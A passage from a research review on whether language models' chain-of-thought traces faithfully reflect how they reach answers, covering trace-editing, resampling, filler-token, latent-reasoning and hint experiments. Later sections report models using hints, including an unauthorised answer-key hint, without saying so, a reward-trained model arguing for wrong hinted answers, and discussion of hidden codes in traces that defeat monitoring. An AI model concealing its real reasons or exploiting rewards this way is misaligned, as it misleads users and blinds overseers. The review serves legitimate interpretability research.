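Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied that last possibility directly. Their task was adding two three-digit numbers, which their model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, might be able to do with or without written steps. They built 256 traces in a fixed format based on the model's own. For $111 + 435$, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. They then changed a digit in one step, for example turning $511 + 30$ into $611 + 30$, and looked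 at the number the model wrote next.

If the model had followed the text, it would have written 641. Averaged over the steps, it wrote the number implied by the altered digit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original sum otherwise. Kang and colleagues took this to mean that when the model gave the original sum, it had already determined its answer independently of the trace. But the rest of the trace still contained $541 + 5$, so the model may have recalculated the sum from other numbers there.

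They then let the model continue freely after the altered digit and sorted the results into four kinds.

| What the model did | 60 traces, labelled by hand | 3,072 traces, labelled by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that made the error fit the correct sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
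| Gave the correct sum without mentioning the error | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one example of the third kind, a number in the trace for $252 + 175$ was changed to 500, and the model then subtracted 325 and reached the correct answer, 427. It is hard to see how the model would have chosen 325 without already having the sum.

A test that compares only final answers would count all but the second kind as cases where the mistake had no effect. These cases make up nearly 97% of the hand-labelled traces, but in most of them the model noticed the altered step and openly corrected it. Open corrections are also ambiguous, because the model may have checked the calculation in that step or noticed that the number didn't fit an answer it already had. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that adds contrary reasoning to a trace, tries to separate these behaviours with two conditions. The added reasoning must change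 the position taken in either the model's reasoning or its answer, and the output must be a coherent argument both with and without the addition. A model that silently overrides its own steps fails the second condition, even if its answer is right.

### Whether an edit changes what it measures

A model doesn't usually write $611 + 30$ after finding that $111 + 400 = 511$. An experimenter who inserts that line into the trace learns how the model treats text it probably would not have written. The model might use its steps in ordinary traces but stop using them once it detects an error. If so, the answer could stay the same after the edit, and the experimenter would underestimate how much the original answer depended on the trace.

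Kang and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-OSS-20B. Besides editing the text, they ran the model on the altered text and copied the resulting activations, one layer at a time, into a run on the original. For the second addition in the trace, the model tended to follow the altered digit when they copied activations in layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when they intervened in earlier or later layers. They interpret this to mean that the early layers check the trace for inconsistencies and then direct attention away from a suspicious number. On this account, an alteration in the middle layers comes too late for the check but before the model has determined the result. Holding the attention weights fixed could also change whether the model followed the altered digit.

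On this account, the model has at least two ways of getting the sum, and the experimenter's edit helps determine which one it uses. The evidence comes mainly from one task that the model may be able to do without written steps, and most of the other steps showed the pattern less clearly. The evidence is still a good reason not to treat the 39.3% as the share of cases in which the model normally uses its steps.

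Using traces that a closely related model wrote on its own avoids some of this difficulty. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) takes traces from two stages of one model's training and gives them to both versions. Without a trace, the versions solved 99% and 98% of 100 arithmetic problems, but the earlier version's traces ended in the correct answer on only 90. The other ten problems each had a naturally written wrong trace, though both versions could solve them alone. The paper concludes from the replays that natural reasoning has "a clear causal effect on the output". As on ARC Easy, a trace may influence a model's answer even when the model doesn't need it.

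*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the start of the trace, lets the model write the rest, and counts how often its responses still contain an expected element. The experiment covers 50 questions and three reasoning models, the largest of them DeepSeek-R1, with 100 responses per model, question and condition. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts affected the outputs, which shows that a trace can change the answer. The experiment doesn't measure how often the model's own thoughts do so.

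### Resampling from each step

Researchers can test a step without editing the trace by having the model continue from its own text. They stop the trace after a given step, have the model finish it many times, and record the answers. They then do the same one step later. If the answers change, the added step made a difference.

Bogdan and colleagues developed this method in *Thought Anchors* (2025), which proposes two measures of a sentence's importance. Resampling importance is the difference between the distribution of final answers when the model continues from just after the sentence and the distribution when it continues from just before it. Counterfactual importance compares the continuations after the sentence with those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning instead, as judged by a similarity score.

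Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out drawbacks of both measures in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. Resampling importance does not show whether a step moved the model towards its eventual answer or away from it, and it can be large even when the step only shifts probability from one irrelevant answer to another. Counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because there are hardly any different continuations to compare with.

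Du and colleagues instead use a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage. Let $s$ be the prompt and all the steps so far, and let $a$ be the next step. The value $V(s)$ is the probability that the model, continuing from $s$, will end with a chosen answer. $Q(s, a)$ is the same probability once $a$ is part of the text. The advantage of the step is the difference:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

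The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the model gave in the original trace. Du and colleagues mostly use the model's own answer, because they want to explain what the model did, even when it was wrong. They estimate each probability from 50 continuations.

The main example is a trace for a competition geometry problem. In one step, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This left the probability of its final answer unchanged, so the advantage was zero. Eighty-five steps later it wrote something that looks much the same, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This time the model had found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

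With 50 continuations per point, chance alone produces many apparent jumps. Du and colleagues therefore looked for places where the probability moved from one stable level to another, pooling the continuations on each side. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% chance that it had raised or lowered the probability by more than 0.1. When they repeated the analysis on separate halves of the continuations, 97% to 99% of the consequential steps replicated, compared with only 10% to 36% of the jumps found by a simple step-by-step significance test.

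They applied this to three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, but still wrote dozens of steps. The researchers also tested the 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning mode on, using a smaller set of problems. With the mode off, 1.8% of that model's steps in the main test data were consequential, and the share was even lower with the mode on. In correct responses without reasoning mode, the steps most often consequential were those in which the model expressed doubt or checked its work. In incorrect responses, the step most often consequential was the final answer, which suggests that the model often produced a wrong answer at the very end without building up to it.

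The 1.8% is probably an underestimate, since Du and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the sufficiently large jumps because they couldn't attribute them to a single step. Their method also doesn't count a slow drift over many steps as consequential, although it sometimes mistakenly attributes one to a single step. When the model answered wrongly with reasoning mode on, the probability of its answer had risen gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%.

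### What zero advantage means

Steps outside the 1.8% may still have contributed to the answer, because the model is free to reason again in each continuation. If it drops a necessary step, it will usually write an equivalent one. Du and colleagues make this point with a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. A step that works out part of the expression may be logically necessary, since a different result might lead to a wrong answer, and still have zero advantage because the model was going to work it out anyway.

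The computing model from the triangle problem behaves in the same way. It reaches 30 from any point in its trace, so $V$ is 1 throughout and no step has any advantage. Yet if the 13 is changed to 14, the model answers 31. A step can therefore matter by one measure and not the other, because advantage identifies steps where the outcome was still uncertain and the model happened to write something that helped settle it, while editing tests whether the answer depends on what a step contains.

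Du and colleagues also counted the responses in which, from the first step onwards, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer. Without reasoning mode, the share rose from 25% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest. Turning the mode on in the smallest model raised it from 24% to 61%. They describe these problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But every continuation included as much further reasoning as the model produced, so the result shows that the model would probably solve the problem once it started writing, not that it already had the answer. This is compatible with Lanham and colleagues' finding on model size but doesn't confirm it.

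Difficulty had a clearer effect. Responses to the hard AIME problems almost always had at least one consequential step, while many responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH500 problems had none. This result and the differences that Lanham and colleagues found between tasks support the general rule that traces are more informative on tasks the model cannot solve without them.

A cue in the prompt can also settle the answer. Du and colleagues took 100 anecdotes from an online forum whose users had clearly judged the author to be in the wrong, and asked the 1.7-billion-parameter model, in reasoning mode, for its own verdict on each. They then repeated the question with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. Without the cue, the model judged the author not to be in the wrong on 37% of the anecdotes, and 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential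 step. With the cue, it gave that verdict on 95%, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step. In a typical cued response, the probability of the expert's verdict stayed close to 1 throughout. The contrast also held when the researchers excluded the anecdotes on which the model had given the same verdict without the cue.

The cue had largely fixed the verdict before the model began its trace. The trace may still have played a part, since the model may have argued for the expert's view each time and then followed its own argument. Zaman and Srivastava tested for this kind of effect with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through a given variable from the part that bypasses it. They found that hints can change a model's answer through the trace even when the trace never mentions them. In such cases the answer depends on the trace, so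 premise 2 holds, but the trace omits the hint that shaped it.

### Finding the important steps by reading

Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 50 continuations per step, a trace with 300 steps requires 15,000. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, a method that needs less compute. It estimates how much each part of a trace affects the log probability of later parts, and the number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of parts. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's estimates matched the models' responses to altered traces better than estimates from alternative methods did. The objection to editing also applies to this comparison, because it depends on altered text.

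Reading the trace and picking out the steps that mattered, as many methods for grading or correcting reasoning do, would take even less computation. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. They gave four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, traces from the 1.7-billion-parameter model run with reasoning mode off, and asked them to rate each step's advantage from −1 to 1. They also fine-tuned the same four models as critics on measured values from other problems.

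The score for both was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the consequential steps come near the top of the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.02, because about 2% of steps are consequential. A perfect ranking would score 1, but the labels are noisy estimates, so a more realistic ceiling is about 0.6, the score of a ranking based on half of the continuations.

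The best judge without fine-tuning scored 0.065 on problems from the main benchmarks and 0.080 on a benchmark kept out of the critics' training. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on main-benchmark traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a correct one. When the stronger critics selected the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% of the selected steps in incorrect responses were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones.

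Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the final answer, so a critic can score well by selecting the last lines. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the step that makes a correct solution possible. Correct responses matter more to someone who wants to know how the model succeeded, but their text gave critics little help in finding the consequential step.

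These results don't show that the steps misdescribe the computation, because advantage depends on what else the model was likely to write, and a reader of a single trace doesn't see that. To recognise the second self-check in the geometry problem as the turning point, a reader would have to know that the model was still about as likely to fail as to succeed before it, and that the earlier self-check had changed nothing. A better judge might infer some of this, since larger judges scored higher among those without fine-tuning, but the larger fine-tuned critics did hardly better than the smallest.

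## Whether the steps mean to the model what they mean to a reader

Cutting and editing a trace can show that the answer depends on the written tokens. Premise 3 also requires that the tokens affect the answer through their ordinary meaning, and tokens can help a model in other ways. Every extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another position at which to compute. Tokens can also store information in a code that only the model can read, as in the private-code model of the triangle problem. Researchers have built small models that benefit from text with no relevant meaning, but it is harder to tell how much those models have in common with large ones that learned from human language.

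### Dots and pauses

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models to solve a problem called 3SUM using a row of dots in place of a written reasoning trace. The task is to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero, adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 00. A written trace for this list gives the sum of every pair: 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The model then only has to find a pair's sum and a third string that add up to 00, as 90 and 10 do.

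The model had four layers and 34 million parameters. Half of its 10 million training examples contained the pair sums, and half had dots instead. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it solved every test problem when given dots. A model trained to answer immediately got 66%, close to chance, despite five times as many passes through its training data. On lists of six strings, models could learn the task with or without dots.

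A dot carries no information about the list, but the attention heads at its position can attend to two earlier strings, and the network can store their sum in the vector there. A later layer can then compare this sum with the rest of the list. Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots' vectors held useful results by freezing all of the trained model except its last attention layer and retraining that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

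Filler dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Since every dot is the same, the text can't carry results from the upper layers back to the lower ones. Dots can therefore help with work that splits into parallel parts, such as adding pairs, but they can't replace a long trace in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Learning to use the dots also took unusual training. Models trained only on dots got about 71% on lists of 14, no better than answering immediately. In another experiment, the written half of the training data contained traces whose later steps depended on earlier results, as most human reasoning does. The models did not benefit from the dots in eight of nine runs, and in the ninth the model seems to have used them little. Models learned to use dots only when the written traces listed all the pair sums, which the network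 can compute in parallel. Tests in 2023 found no benefit from filler for Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, but Pfau and colleagues warn against assuming the same of larger models.

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) had tried a similar idea on ordinary language tasks. They added a "pause" token, whose vector the model learns during training. In pretraining, they inserted pauses at random places, making up 10% of the text. In fine-tuning and testing, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. Their one-billion-parameter model did better than a normally trained one on eight of nine tasks. Its exact-match score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, improved by 18%, but its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When they added pauses only in fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and the GSM8K result got worse.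 As with the dots, the model had to learn to use the extra positions.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on text that looks like reasoning but is about a different problem. The models had to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The correct traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore, and for each one it adds the number of moves taken to reach it to an estimate of the moves remaining. It repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest total, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal. Each operation becomes a line in the trace. For example, `create 3 4 c5 c7` means the search has added cell (3, 4), which took 5 moves to reach and is at least 7 moves from the goal. A program can check every line, which nobody can do for a long trace in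 English.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only mazes and their solution paths, and another also saw the correct A* trace before each path. For a third, they shuffled the traces, so each maze had the trace from a different maze but kept its own correct path. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, using 50,000 mazes, with the traces written in English sentences. All the training mazes came from one generator, Wilson's algorithm, and the test mazes came from five. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved.

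| Model and training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves (Drunkard's Walk) | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
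| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Models trained from scratch on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and both did far better than models trained without traces. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze it was given. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped traces in a smaller training set, accuracy dipped as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered as it approached 100%. They infer that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness.

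So the swapped traces can't have improved accuracy by giving the model information about the maze it was solving. The experiment doesn't show how they did improve it. They may have helped the model learn about mazes, or given it more positions to compute with when it answered.

The swapped model's success also doesn't show that the other model made no use of what its correct traces meant. When that model solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single bad line makes a whole trace invalid. However, in 8.2% of its responses across the test sets, the trace followed the rules of A* but the model gave a different path from the one the trace led to. In a separate test, on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct paths came after a valid trace.

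Valmeekam and colleagues call the Qwen3-8B results "largely consistent" with the others because swapped traces brought large gains over the untuned model, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. But training on paths alone brought larger gains on four of the five kinds of maze. The swapped traces therefore seem to have done slight harm, while correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78% to 99%. These are preliminary results for one model, whose pretraining data may have included similar mazes, and correct traces did worse than no traces on the caves. Still, they are evidence that a trace's content can matter more for a pretrained model than for one trained from scratch.

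Other experiments with pretrained models suggest the opposite. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which Llama and Qwen models trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers did better at answering questions than models trained on correct traces. In another, a small model improved a great deal after training on traces full of wrong arithmetic. Because all these experiments train a model to write a particular kind of trace, they show what a model can learn to do and are weaker evidence of how a deployed model uses the traces it already writes.

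### A trace as stored state

*State over Tokens* uses an analogy to show how tokens can matter without explaining anything. Suppose you have to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but you lose your memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval. You would write whatever helped you continue, perhaps in abbreviations nobody else could follow, and you might do several calculations in your head before writing one result. Someone who read the board afterwards could easily misunderstand it.

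The paper makes this precise with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i \, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A program that extends a sequence one number at a time writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but they don't include the rule it uses, and other rules could produce them. A program that computes two numbers per call and writes only the second would write 1, 5, 42. A third program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and correctly report 42 after subtracting 10 from the last number, but a reader who took the written numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

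On this view, a trace is a state that carries what the next pass needs, rather than a log of what earlier passes did. The computing model's line $c^2 = 169$ would be a stored result, and the squaring and adding that produced it could have happened in many ways. The dots in 3SUM are an extreme case, because the useful sums are in the vectors at the dots' positions. One could recover them by running the network again on the same text, but not by reading it. *State over Tokens* also describes a tension in asking one text both to continue a calculation and to describe it, since the most useful notes for continuing it may describe it poorly.

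The Catalan programs establish only that such codes are possible. They don't show that any language model uses one.

### The objection to calling traces thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to call this text "intermediate tokens" instead of "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". They criticize, among other things, the "aha moment" that DeepSeek-AI reported in its reasoning model's traces. A person who says "aha" has just had a change of internal state, but for the model, they argue, the next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token in its input.

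This argument overlooks the possibility that the word was likely because of something the network had just computed. In the geometry trace that Du and colleagues studied, only the second of two similar remarks about a possible error coincided with a jump in the probability of the final answer. A reader couldn't have told the two remarks apart by their wording, and that problem is closer to Kambhampati and colleagues' practical concern.

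They are also concerned about treating trace length as a measure of effort. They tested the model trained on Wilson mazes on 100 grids where the start and goal lay in open space. It solved only five and often kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. These grids were trivial to search, so the length reflected how unfamiliar the problem was.

They also cite experiments with human readers. In one, participants who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept it, right or wrong, when they saw the trace or a summary of it. In another, DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them lowest for interpretability. These results concern plausibility and legibility, and traces could lead people to trust wrong answers even if they were faithful.

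Kambhampati and colleagues leave open whether a trace sometimes means what it appears to mean. But they think models may imitate the way people write out solutions, so a match between the trace and the computation could be accidental and users shouldn't rely on it. They exempt calls to external tools, which must have a meaning outside the model. They recommend checking the answer, and training the intermediate tokens purely for accuracy even if the tokens stop looking like language. A doctor could use an independent check to find out whether a diagnosis is right, but not whether the model based it on the scan. Training purely for accuracy would also give up the readable plans that Korbak and colleagues want to monitor, though Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that such monitoring may be illusory.

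### What pretraining on human language changes

The main reply, from Korbak and colleagues, is that pretraining on human text makes a model tend to use words much as people do. *State over Tokens* treats this as a hypothesis and suggests, as a reason for it, that an elaborate code would go against the patterns the model has learned or require extra computation. The maze models had no such tendency because they were trained from scratch, with a vocabulary of 944 tokens that their training data used only for mazes.

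Some of the editing experiments support this reply. When Kang and colleagues altered a digit in a trace, the model usually pointed out the error and corrected it. To correct $611 + 30$, the model has to treat 611 as a number that doesn't fit the earlier steps, so the digits are probably not arbitrary storage. Their ordinary meaning was available to the model, although the model may still have reached its answer by another route.

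Rewording is a more direct test for a hidden code. If the choice of words carries information, a paraphrase should destroy that information and lower accuracy. Lanham and colleagues reworded the early parts of short traces and found no drop in accuracy. But a paraphrase normally keeps the numbers, so it would miss a code like the one that adds 10. To detect that code, an experimenter would have to change a number and check whether the model's later steps follow from it by ordinary arithmetic. Translating a trace changes more of the wording, but accuracy could then fall just because the model is worse at the other language. Passing any one of these tests therefore rules out only some codes.

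### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model can also carry its state forward without any text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought". In Coconut's latent mode, the last layer's vector at the final position becomes the next input, instead of a sampled token. The model returns to ordinary tokens to give its answer.

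The model learns this in stages, starting from written traces. At stage $k$, vectors replace the first $k$ steps, and training rewards the model for predicting the remaining text. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\left(S^{(k+1 \ldots M)} \mid h_k, x\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $S$ is a trace of $M$ steps and $h_k$ is the latent state after $k$ of them. In the triangle example, at stage 4 the model would have to write steps 5 and 6 after processing only the question and some vectors. This rewards $h_4$ for making the later steps likely. It doesn't require the vector to represent $c^2 = 169$, and Hao and colleagues point out that the model may therefore learn a more effective representation than the words it replaces.

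They tested the method with GPT-2, a small model even in 2024, on puzzles that require finding a path of up to six steps through statements about how concepts are related. A model trained on written traces often invented links or ended at the wrong concept. Coconut did better, and its accuracy rose as vectors replaced more of the steps. Hao and colleagues suggest this is because a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes the same trade-off, in which committing to a token allows precise computation but risks an early mistake. The vectors also improved accuracy on GSM8K, but Hao and colleagues claim an advantage over written traces only for logical puzzles.

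Coconut's reasoning steps are vectors, so there is no text for a reader to misunderstand. There is also no reason to expect a long calculation to pass through readable words, so the argument from necessity for monitoring traces doesn't apply. Researchers can still examine the vectors. Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words partway through to see which steps it would write next, and researchers can also convert a vector into token probabilities in the usual way. But training never required the vectors to correspond to words, so the words obtained this way are only a hypothesis about what the vector does in the computation.

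## Whether the trace leaves out what decided the answer

A trace can leave out the reason for the answer even if all its steps matter and mean what they appear to mean, as the copying model's trace does. Premise 4, that the trace omits nothing decisive, is hard to test in general because nobody has a list of everything that decided a model's answer. So researchers usually add one cause themselves and check whether the trace mentions it.

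### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a line saying that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. Another language model, the judge, usually does this.

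The result is a rate of admission among the answers that switched:

$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

In an invented example, researchers ask a model 200 questions with and without a hint. When the hint is added, the model keeps its answer on 150 questions, switches to an option that wasn't hinted at on 10, and switches to the hinted option on 40. Of those 40 traces, 12 mention the hint, so the admission rate is 12/40, or 30%. The rate excludes the other 160 cases, even if their traces mention the hint.

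Experimenters can run the test without access to the network's internals because they know what they changed, but it checks for only that one cause. Barez and colleagues point out that a low rate is evidence of unfaithful traces, but a high rate doesn't show that the rest of the trace contributed to the answer or that the trace mentions the other important factors.

In an early test of this in 2023, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter, but the pattern never appeared in their traces. When that letter was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

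### Reasoning models

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 had no reasoning training. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises a study in which Chen and colleagues gave the test to two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or made-up metadata containing the answer. In one of the more troubling hints, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information.

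When Claude used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1. For the troubling hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the models seldom mentioned the hints because they seldom needed their traces to reach an answer. If so, training a model on problems that demand more reasoning might make it use its trace more and mention more of what influenced it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The rate at which it mentioned the hints at first rose, in relative terms, by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level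 science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it argued for the wrong answer instead. In one example, the question was which of four things increases the risk of cancer. A hint pointed to fish, and the model argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

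Anthropic lists several limits of the study, including its contrived multiple-choice setting. The most important is that the questions weren't hard enough to require a trace. Choosing the option a hint names takes no calculation, so the model didn't need to write the hint down to use it.

### How much the rate depends on the test

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. He used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One kind only moved the hinted option to the top of the list and rarely changed an answer. The other five changed answers 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active for each token explained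 little of the variation.

Young also classified the same responses in two stages. The first stage counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain phrases, such as "professor believes". A panel of three language models then classified the remaining traces.

| What the hint claimed | Switches | Admission, Claude judge | Admission, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
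| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by the Claude judge and the highest by the phrase search. The judge had to determine whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A trace that reports the professor's view and then argues for the option on other grounds would pass the phrase search but could fail with the judge. The two methods therefore measure different things, and Young's finding that models are least open about social pressure holds only under the judge's stricter test.

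Estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges the hint vary just as much. Chen and colleagues measured 39%, Chua and Evans 59%, and Young 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the method. Young suggests his figures are higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge counted more statements as acknowledgments, and the hosted model may have changed. An admission rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hints and the judge. Even so, with Claude as the judge, each of the 12 models failed to acknowledge the hint in at least a tenth of the cases where it switched its answer.

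A user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. In a rougher keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this systematic suppression, but the final answers may omit the hints simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

The test can also count switches that the hint didn't cause. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 GPQA questions twice without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a hint pointing to the correct answer, those 16 would have looked like switches that the trace failed to explain.

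In the invented example, suppose 8 of the 40 switches would have happened anyway, and none of those 8 traces mentioned the hint. The admission rate would then be 12 of the 32 switches the hint caused, or 37.5%, instead of 30%. METR notes that Anthropic's later work corrects for guessing among all the options, but not for guessing between the two or three that remain once a model has ruled out the others. This should be less of a problem with hints that point to wrong answers, like Young's, because a model is less likely to arrive at one particular wrong option by chance.

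### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Real users rarely put false answer keys in their prompts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting hints in the prompts. They built 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions comparing, for example, the locations of two places or the release dates of two films. The questions in a pair differ only in the order of the places or films, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. They sampled ten responses to each question from 15 models.

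In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no in 198 of 200 responses. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it incorrectly said no in 126 of 200. In a trace for the first question, the model compared hemispheres. In one for the second, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each trace is coherent by itself, but the model switched rules between them, and comparing hemispheres would have led it to answer yes to the second question.

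Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Over all questions making the same comparison, the model's answers leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5%.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Claude's rate was slightly higher with the largest budget. On some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information, it now wrote a longer trace with invented reasons for a yes or a no.

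These figures can't be compared directly with the admission rates because they have a different denominator. They are shares of all question pairs, including the many on which the model was consistent, while Chen and colleagues' 25% is a share of the answers that a hint had changed. The 0.04% therefore shows that a leaning towards yes or no rarely overturned Claude's answers. Claude's traces might still leave out the leaning in the cases where it did.

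Another possible explanation for the contradictions is that changing the word order affects which facts the model recalls, and the trace might then correctly report what it recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues can't rule this out, but they give two reasons to doubt that it explains all the contradictions. Models sometimes kept their facts the same for one version of a question and altered them for the other, and the researchers could partly predict the model's leaning from its activations before the trace began.

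The recall explanation works best when a model gives two different release dates for the same film. The trace may then be missing only the reason the model retrieved different dates. The explanation works less well when the facts stay the same but the standard of argument changes, as in the river example. In both cases, though, the order of the names affected the answer. Barez and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from Anthropic's research on network internals, in which a model described adding two numbers digit by digit but left out the shortcut it had also used.

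### Whether silence makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava accept that traces omit hints. In their version of the test, with three small models and three sets of questions, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint when the model switched its answer after a hint was added. They object to calling all of these traces unfaithful, and applied several other measures to them.

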